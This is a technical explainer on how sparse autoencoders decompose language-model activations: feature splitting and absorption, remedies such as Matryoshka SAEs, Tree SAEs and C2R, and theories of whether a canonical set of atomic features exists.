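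$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j}{\text{average of } z_j} - 1$$

This equals −1 when the latent is silent and 0 when it fires at its average strength. Now consider only the tokens on which another latent, $i$, is silent. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, then

$$\min_{z_i = 0} \tilde{z}_j \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_i = 0} \tilde{z}_j$$

For perpendicular directions, the middle term is 0. The condition then requires that, while latent $i$ is inactive, latent $j$ is sometimes at or below its average and sometimes at or above it.

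Unrelated latents easily satisfy the condition. If each fires independently on 5% of tokens with strength 1, its average is 0.05 and $\tilde{z}_j$ is either −1 or 19. The interval between these values includes every possible value of $-\cos\theta$.

A parent latent and its child, such as "dog" and "labrador", fail this condition. Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so $\tilde{z}$ for "labrador" is always −1 on those inputs. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate directions for the two can always lower its loss by changing one of them.

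Splitting removes the conflict because, if the dictionary has one latent per breed and none for dogs in general, no latent's firing implies another's. Dorrell proves that mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition as long as some tokens activate none of them. If at least half of all tokens activate none, they satisfy it whatever the angles between their directions. Keeping a "dog" latent that fires only on breeds without their own latents also removes the conflict, which is called feature absorption.

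An optimal dictionary would leave out a complete "dog" latent even if the model represented dogs and labradors separately, so the absence of a general latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the general feature.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training. Most of those pairs are presumably unrelated and would pass anyway, so the results on other text are more informative. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent fires on French loan words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is active whenever a certain grammatical latent is, which makes it that latent's parent. Two latents can be unrelated in one kind of text and parent and child in another, so a dictionary that suits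 its training data may be poorly organized for other data.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes that every token gets the best possible strengths, which a real encoder only approximates.

### Description length as a stopping rule

If the training objective favours ever finer latents, we need another criterion for deciding how fine they should be. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose treating a dictionary as a code for communicating activations. The best dictionary is then the one that describes the activations accurately in the fewest bits.

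A wider dictionary needs more bits to identify each latent. Identifying one latent among 4,096 takes $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits, while identifying one among 131,072 takes 17. If the narrower dictionary uses 60 latents per token, identifying them takes 720 bits. At equal accuracy, the wider dictionary is more concise only if it uses 42 or fewer. If we also encode each latent's strength with 8 bits, the totals per latent are 20 and 25 bits, and the wider dictionary is more concise only if it uses fewer than 48.

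Counting the bits needed to identify active latents is not enough to rule out extreme splitting. A dictionary with a separate latent for each of a billion training tokens could identify the only active one in 30 bits, but would describe new text badly. A usable rule must therefore compare dictionaries at equal accuracy on new data, or include the size of the dictionary itself in the total number of bits.

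Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Latents for substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments. These segments are general enough to recur in many digits and specific enough that a few of them describe each one. Digit images are far simpler than language, so the result illustrates the principle but doesn't indicate how wide a language model's dictionary should be.

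They also require that a person be able to understand each latent separately and add up the meanings, which brevity alone does not guarantee. They suggest that minimising description length favours hierarchical dictionaries, which could describe a shared general part once instead of repeating it in every narrow latent.

### When the pieces still cover the parent

Some splits do little harm. The three base64 latents together seem to cover everything that the single one covered, so a researcher can recover the general concept by checking whether any of them fires. The same is true of the uppercase and lowercase "L" latents. Chanin and colleagues don't think such a split is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some tasks require the distinction. The researcher still has to find all the latents, since a monitor that uses only the digit latent will miss most base64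 text, and ablating that latent leaves the other two in place.

Splitting loses the general concept when no small set of latents covers it. Training a probe on an increasing number of latents, and comparing its F1 with that of a probe trained on the model's raw activations, tests for this. If the F1 of the latent probe approaches that of the raw-activation probe with two or three latents, the split is harmless. If it levels off well below, some cases of the concept are missing from all the main latents.

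In every Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, the best single latents for first letters performed worse than a probe on the raw activations. Part of the gap comes from harmless splits, which adding a second latent fixes. But one SAE has a latent for "starts with S" that fires on most such words, though not on "short". Using the latent for "short" as well would recover only that one word.

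## Why general latents develop gaps

The latent that misses "short" belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues chose it because its encoder direction is closer than any other latent's to a linear probe for words that start with S. It detects those words with an F1 of 0.81. Someone who looked only at the tokens where it fires would conclude that it represents "starts with S" and would miss the gap, which is visible only when one checks all the words that start with S.

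Gemma can name the first letter of "short", and the probe classifies the word correctly, so the activation must contain the information. To find which latent carries it, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of "short". They ablated latents one at a time at the token "short" and measured the change in Gemma's score for S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating a latent that fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent lowered it by less than 0.5.

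This might happen because the "short" latent contains part of the "starts with S" direction, or because the later layers have to identify the word before they can spell it. To tell which, Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe from the latent's decoder direction and ablated only what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model's answer depends on the "starts with S" component and not on the rest of the latent.

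That component is easy to overlook because the latent's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent fires about five times as strongly, so on "short" it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent adds on other words. The model therefore treats "short" like any other word that starts with S, and only the dictionary makes it an exception.

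### Why a gap lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with an SAE of four latents, trained on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features of strength 1. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it still occurred in 5% of inputs but only together with its parent. In this setup, the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent mixed the two features.

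Leaving aside the other two features, 20% of inputs contain the parent alone and 5% contain both parent and child. If decoder directions have length one, the mixed latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reproduce the sum of the two perpendicular features.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active latents | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
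| Average total strength | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

In the "Canada" example, the gap appeared when the dictionary gained a third latent. Here the gap appears even though the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, so choosing the right width is not enough to prevent it.

Chanin and colleagues also prove the point for any parent and child with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent keeps its decoder direction $f_1$, but its encoder row becomes $f_1 - \delta f_2$. The child latent keeps its encoder row $f_2$, but its decoder direction becomes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the parent latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the child latent with strength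 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, while the total strength is $2-\delta$, so more absorption always lowers the penalty, provided that the child occurs at all. In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which most SAEs don't allow. But the conclusion still holds with the length fixed at one. The total strength is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ rises, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

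Absorption does not depend on this penalty. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 artificial features with $k = 2$.

The proof also shows that absorption requires a latent for the child feature. If a dictionary has a latent for "short", that latent can also represent "starts with S" without any additional latent firing. But the general latent still has to fire on a rare word that has no latent of its own. The words that the general latent misses therefore depend on which other latents the dictionary contains.

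### Partial absorption

Every feature in the toy case has a strength of exactly 1, but the strengths of real features presumably vary. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly and retrained the SAE. The mixed latent adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it can't by itself reproduce an input with a different proportion. The parent latent made up the difference by firing weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75.

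In partial absorption, the parent latent is still active, but so weakly that a monitor with a threshold suited to the latent's usual strength of about 1 would miss it.

The parent latent can weaken even if the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Many features that tend to occur together could therefore weaken each other's latents, although the weakening in this run was much milder than in the strict hierarchy.

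### Counting the gaps

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in real dictionaries using first letters, because every token's first letter is known. For each letter, they identify the main latents, including any harmless splits such as the uppercase and lowercase "L" latents. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents, and estimate the effect of ablating each latent that is active on those tokens. A token counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

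They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries, as expected if more words have their own latents, but two widths are too few to show whether complete parent latents return in far wider dictionaries. The rate was also higher at lower L0, where training penalizes each active latent more heavily.

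Later measurements indicate the size of the L0 effect. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.19 for an L0 of 100. Both SAEs had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and the same text. More training does not seem to help. When Jin and colleagues doubled the amount of text in a separate comparison, the rate went from 0.20 to 0.21.

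Raising L0 further replaces one error with another. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with the latent for Z doing best at the lowest L0 available and those for other letters at around 30 to 50.

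The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses partial absorption, since it requires the main latents to be completely inactive, and it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the word doesn't change the answer.

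Chanin and colleagues propose a variant that avoids the last problem by replacing ablation with projection. It measures how much each latent contributes to the activation's component along the probe, as a share of that component. Dalili and Mahdavi use a test of this kind on GPT-2, for families of concepts as well as first letters. They count a case as full absorption when the main latents are practically inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the component. A second score covers partial cases by measuring how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short. Without ablation, these tests don't show whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

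Comparisons between papers also need care because the word has a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, the collapse of child features such as "apple" and "pear" into one direction for "fruit". They suppose that $k$ children are present at once, that each adds a part of its own of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. A single parent latent is then cheaper than one latent per child when

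$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty per latent must be at least 0.5. With one child the condition can never hold, and a token is only one word, so this kind of collapse can't explain the gap at "short". The evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test on Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.41, although the theory predicted a negative one. They then developed a different measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 on word families they had not used before.

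### Matryoshka SAEs

Since absorption lowers the ordinary loss, several researchers have changed the loss. Bussmann and colleagues do this with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires several groups of them, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, these nested groups, or prefixes, contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and finally all 65,536. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

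$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

The toy case shows how this discourages gaps. Suppose the first prefix contains only the parent latent and the second contains both the parent and child latents. When both features are present, the first prefix has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires, because it misses only the child feature, and 2 if the parent latent is silent, because it misses both. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss each time the two features occur together. It also lowers the total activation strength in the full dictionary by $2-\sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$, but this reduces the loss by only 0.06 if $\lambda = 0.1$.

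Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of 20 features. An ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. They then studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a complete latent for female words and a separate one for "Lily".

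On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70%, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better than six other types of SAE in two tests by Bussmann and colleagues. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender coincide, such as data where every nurse is a woman. The researcher then ablates the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier becomes more accurate. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher ablates the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. A general latent with gaps would do badly on both tests, because ablating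 it leaves part of the concept in place.

The protection depends on the parent and child falling into different groups. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every prefix contains both, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in an ordinary SAE. Small prefixes can also distort the parent latent. If a single latent had to reconstruct the toy inputs alone, its best direction would be tilted about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child, because the child is sometimes present and no other latent can represent it. Bussmann and colleagues found only small overlaps of this kind in their artificial tree, so the distortion may be minor in practice. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting also doesn't remove all redundancy between latents.

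### Tree SAE

A Matryoshka SAE has an order but no record of which latent is whose parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build that record into the dictionary. They arrange the latents in two or four layers and assign each latent either to a parent in an earlier layer or to a root, which leaves it free to fire on its own. If $z_c$ is the strength that the encoder computes for a child latent and $z_p^*$ is the final strength of its parent, the child's final strength is

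$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The child latent can now fire only when its parent fires, so it can't fully absorb the parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer must also reconstruct the input together with all earlier layers.

This second requirement matters because joint firing alone doesn't make two latents parent and child. Cao and colleagues examined one latent that fires mainly on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and the time latent fires faintly whenever it does. The firing rule alone would make the political latent a child of the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and require both latents' decoder directions to align with it. The political latent fails this test. In GPT-2 small, more pairs passed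 from the Tree SAE than from any other type of SAE they tried.

On the same model, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE. It also reconstructed activations better than both the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, so reducing absorption does not always require worse reconstruction.

The main drawback is dead latents, which never fire. A child latent whose parent rarely fires gets little training, so every few thousand steps the procedure moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly. Halfway through training, it attaches any that are still dead to the root. Cao and colleagues report that the Tree SAE still has many more dead latents than other types of SAE, and that some of its parent-child pairs are still unrelated.

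The rule also allows absorption in two ways. First, a parent latent satisfies it by firing at any strength above zero, so partial absorption remains possible. Second, each latent has only one parent, although most features have several. For example, "short" starts with S and is also an adjective. If its latent is a child of "starts with S", the rule doesn't stop it from absorbing "adjective".

### Consistency across a batch

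Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary structure and add a penalty, which they call cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R). The usual penalty applies to one token at a time, whereas C2R measures how a latent behaves over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent $i$ it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction, and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

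averaged over all latents. Here $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s strengths across the batch, $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative.

In a batch of 100 toy inputs, 20 contain only the parent feature and 5 contain both parent and child. Without absorption, the parent latent fires 25 times and the child latent 5 times, all at strength 1, so the bracket is $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$. With full absorption, the parent latent fires 20 times at strength 1 and the child latent 5 times at strength 1.41, so the bracket is $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$. Full absorption therefore raises the bracket but lowers the ordinary sum of strengths from 30 to about 27.

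However, the bracket first dips to 7.07 at one-third absorption before it rises. Jin and colleagues prove that it rises only above a threshold of absorption, which is lower when the parent's activity without the child is larger relative to the child's activity. They checked 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs and found that 88.1% were above their threshold. For a pair with the median ratio they report, the threshold is about 10% absorption.

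The remaining factor, $\rho_{ij}^2$, is 0 when the two decoder directions are perpendicular, 0.1 at one-third absorption and 0.5 at full absorption, so in the toy case the whole penalty is lowest with no absorption. But this relies on the true features being perpendicular. If a model's directions for a parent and child are somewhat alike, the factor pushes the latents away from those directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

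Finding the most similar latent among 65,536 at every step would be slow. The search is instead limited to random blocks of 8,192 latents, and the penalty is applied only at every fifth step, so it adds little to the training time. Doubling the chosen penalty weight lowered absorption only from 0.059 to 0.043 and noticeably worsened reconstruction.

### How the remedies compare

Jin and colleagues trained several types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. One of these, the earlier OrtSAE method, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The output score in the table is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 0 if they are as far off as when the activation is deleted. Higher is better in the last three columns.

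| Type | Absorption rate | Output score | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

Jin and colleagues call C2R the best method among those that preserve reconstruction, which excludes the Matryoshka SAE because of a difference of about 0.003 in the output score. That difference seems small given that the Matryoshka SAE has roughly half the absorption and better scores on both concept tests. At layer 20, the Matryoshka SAE and C2R had the same output score, slightly above BatchTopK's, and the Matryoshka SAE still had less absorption (0.021 against 0.026). C2R's stronger advantage is that it can be added to other types of SAE with little extra training time. It leads OrtSAE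 by a large margin in targeted probe perturbation, but its lead in absorption is uncertain because the ranges over five training runs overlap.

On Llama 3 8B the pattern was similar, with rates of 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.035 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.041 for C2R. On Qwen3 8B, every type scored below 0.01, including the unmodified BatchTopK SAE. The results don't show whether that layer of Qwen3 has very little absorption to remove or the first-letter test fails to detect it there.

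Even a rate of 0.036 can matter because the errors are systematic. A general latent that misses "short" does so consistently under the same conditions, so a few such exceptions could matter more than the same number of random errors. With first letters, a researcher can list the exceptions and add the latents that cover them. Chanin and colleagues worry about features such as bias or deception, for which no comparable list of labelled cases exists. For those features, low rates on spelling give some reason to prefer one type of SAE over another, but they don't show which cases a particular latent misses.

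## Whether there is one correct set of features

If a "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", calling this an error assumes that there is a correct set of features and that it includes "starts with S". Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller parts). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one exists under certain assumptions, and that wider SAEs recover more of it.

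"Correct" could also mean correct for some purpose. Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers ask for atomic or unique latents without saying what the latents are for. They argue that if the purpose is to explain a model to people, latents and concepts should correspond one to one, no latent should be dead, and only a few should fire on each input. The right width is then the number of concepts, because a narrower dictionary has to omit or merge concepts and a wider one has dead or duplicate latents. But the number of concepts depends on how fine-grained the explanation is, so a dictionary could be right for one explanation and wrong for another. This doesn't settle whether the model has its own set of features.

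### Stitching two dictionaries together

Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, a researcher can add a latent from one dictionary to another trained on the same layer. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If adding a latent from a wide SAE lowers a narrow SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE missed, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice, so the latent can only replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE.

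Trying every combination would take too long, so they link each latent of the wide SAE to every latent of the narrow SAE whose cosine similarity with it reaches 0.7, the threshold described earlier. They then swap each linked group as a unit.

They did this with SAEs for GPT-2 of widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest. One fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the narrowest SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the narrow SAE's squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The wider SAE's error rises half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The other 879 latents each resemble at least one of the 768 narrow ones, so some of them must share a counterpart, as they would if features had split.

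Novel latents seem to come from the extra width, since 94% of latents had a counterpart when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width. The narrow dictionary is therefore incomplete, and does not just cover everything at a lower resolution. This is little evidence on whether a canonical set exists, because if GPT-2 had 100,000 features, any dictionary of 768 latents would leave most of them out. The error was still falling at the largest width, so a complete dictionary, if there is one, would be wider than any they trained.

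Some latents in wide SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a narrower SAE, which is harder to reconcile with a canonical set of features. Each of these latents seems to combine several others, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square", which is the reverse of feature splitting.

### Taking single latents apart

If wide dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to describe each latent.

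A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sports, words starting with R, Ireland and sports leagues, among others. To test whether the parts were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

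The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with that SAE's and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from those of a narrow one.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents are only partly combinations of general parts. The rest may include directions specific to Einstein or rugby that no such combination can produce. Some of the parts also look like the result of absorption. The latent for "Einstein" contains a component for the word's first letter, as the latent for "short" did, although the model represents first letters as general features. When a latent decomposes, the cause may therefore be a fault in the dictionary rather than a lack of atomic features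 in the model.

The settings of these SAEs make that plausible. Their width grows 128-fold, but their L0 stays between 35 and 44. So the widest SAE has little more room than the narrowest to represent Einstein, scientists and Germany with separate latents on the same token.

Decomposability also depends on the training objective. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and its meta-SAE together and penalizes latents that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. If $d_i$ is a latent's decoder direction and $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty is

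$$q_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0.37 for a squared error of 1. Training alternates between ten steps on the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps on the meta-SAE. This repeatedly pushes the main SAE's latents away from what the meta-SAE has learned to reconstruct.

On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the average correlation between the firing of different latents fell by 7.5%. The average score for verbal explanations rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing apart directions that share real structure.

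Levinson's examples are mostly words with several meanings. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", whether it meant "excessively" or "also", and the new SAE had one for each meaning. In Gemma 2 9B, the method separated edible cookies from browser cookies. However, the explanation of the mixed latent for "too" scored 0.73, while the explanations of the two latents that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17. Separating unrelated meanings of a word is also easier to justify than separating Einstein from scientists, because Einstein was a scientist.

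### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues begin with a postulate about the model instead of with a trained dictionary. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The matrix $A$ contains $M$ directions, called atoms. The list $z(x)$ gives the strength of each atom on input $x$. Strengths cannot be negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The atoms must also differ enough that two different lists never produce the same vector. Formally, there must be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two different lists with at most $K$ active atoms each has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so $A$ never maps it to zero.

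Their uniqueness theorem adds the assumption that $z$ is rich. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together on some inputs, and their strengths must vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Any dictionary that describes every input exactly then obeys strict limits:

- It can't manage with fewer than $K$ active latents per input, however wide it is.
- If it has $M$ latents and at most $K$ are active, it is the atomic dictionary in some order.
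- If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it needs at least $2K$ active ones on some input.

The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes is a counterexample only if colour and form always have the same relative strength. In that case, it needs one active latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. But if "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, a latent halfway between them can at best give 0.75 of each, with a squared error of 0.125. Latents for other proportions would reduce the error, but no finite number would cover every proportion exactly.

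The shapes also violate the richness assumption because none is both blue and red. The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur, so it doesn't cover features that exclude one another. It also doesn't cover parent and child features, because a child never occurs without its parent. A word has only one first letter, and "short" always starts with S, so the theorem doesn't determine whether "starts with S" belongs to a canonical set.

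### The recovery principle

Even if atoms exist, a real SAE may have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and it learns from a particular collection of text. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns this case. It says that an SAE of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common, which equals the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would miss. An atom counts as recovered if some latent closely matches both its direction and its firing pattern. The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$, but it must be larger if the definition of a close match is stricter.

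The theorem assumes that the SAE's error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible for its width with at most $K$ latents active. A dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would have an error of at most a constant times $T(m)$, so the SAE's error can't be much higher. Missing atom $i$ would add error roughly proportional to $p_i$, so the SAE must recover the atom if $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$.

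This theorem requires each atom to sometimes occur without each of the others, and the strengths of the active atoms to vary over their whole range. It doesn't require every combination of atoms to occur, so features can exclude one another.

Suppose that $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, so the second most common atom occurs a quarter as often as the most common. The sum of $1/i^2$ over all $i$ above $m$ is about $1/m$, so the condition becomes $1/i^2 \ge C/m$, or

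$$i \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

With $C = 4$, an SAE of width 4,096 recovers at least the 32 most common atoms, and one of width 131,072 recovers at least the 181 most common, including the same 32. More generally, if $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows in proportion to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. This is slower than the width grows, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks, from 0.8% to 0.14% in this example.

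The value of 4 is only illustrative. The constant in the proof grows so fast with $K$ that it exceeds $10^{74}$ at $K = 32$, so the theorem guarantees nothing at a practical width unless the dictionary has room for nearly every atom. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated atoms recover far more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for its qualitative prediction that common atoms appear first and stay as the dictionary grows.

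### Parents and children in the theory

The recovery principle does not allow for parents and children, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for hierarchies. Atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If $p_i$ is now the share of inputs on which family $i$ is active, and $T(n)$ is the sum of these shares beyond the $n$ most common families, the SAE recovers all three members when

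$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

The division by three reflects the three latents that each family needs. This version guarantees only the firing patterns, because the directions are no longer unique. If the parent has direction $a_p$ and strength $z_p$, and the child has $a_c$ and $z_c$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

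Both sides give the same vector, and their parent latents fire on the same inputs, but their child latents have different directions. Even the theory that favours a canonical set therefore fixes only the firing patterns of a parent and child.

Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$, which lowers the parent latent's strength whenever the child is present. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. Suppose the parent has strength 0.2 and the child has strength 1. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the parent latent would need a strength of $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, but strengths cannot be negative. If the parent latent's strength were zero instead, the reconstruction would contain 0.5 of the parent's direction rather than 0.2. Absorption therefore makes the reconstruction less accurate here, though it did not in Chanin and colleagues' toy case, where parent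 and child both had strength 1.

The assumption is plausible for topics, since a text can be strongly about hash browns and only weakly about food in general. It is less plausible for spelling, because "short" starts with S as fully as any other S word, so the strength of that feature presumably varies little. The theorem may therefore protect least against absorption in first-letter features, where researchers have measured absorption most.

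Dorrell's result that a complete parent latent cannot coexist with its child in an optimal dictionary does not contradict this theorem. Dorrell assumes the ordinary penalty on strengths, while Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents.

### Testing the theory on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents of a narrow SAE will reappear in every wider one, that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both, and that wide enough SAEs will contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically so that a search engine can compare texts. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, raising L0 from 32 to 128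 as the width increased.

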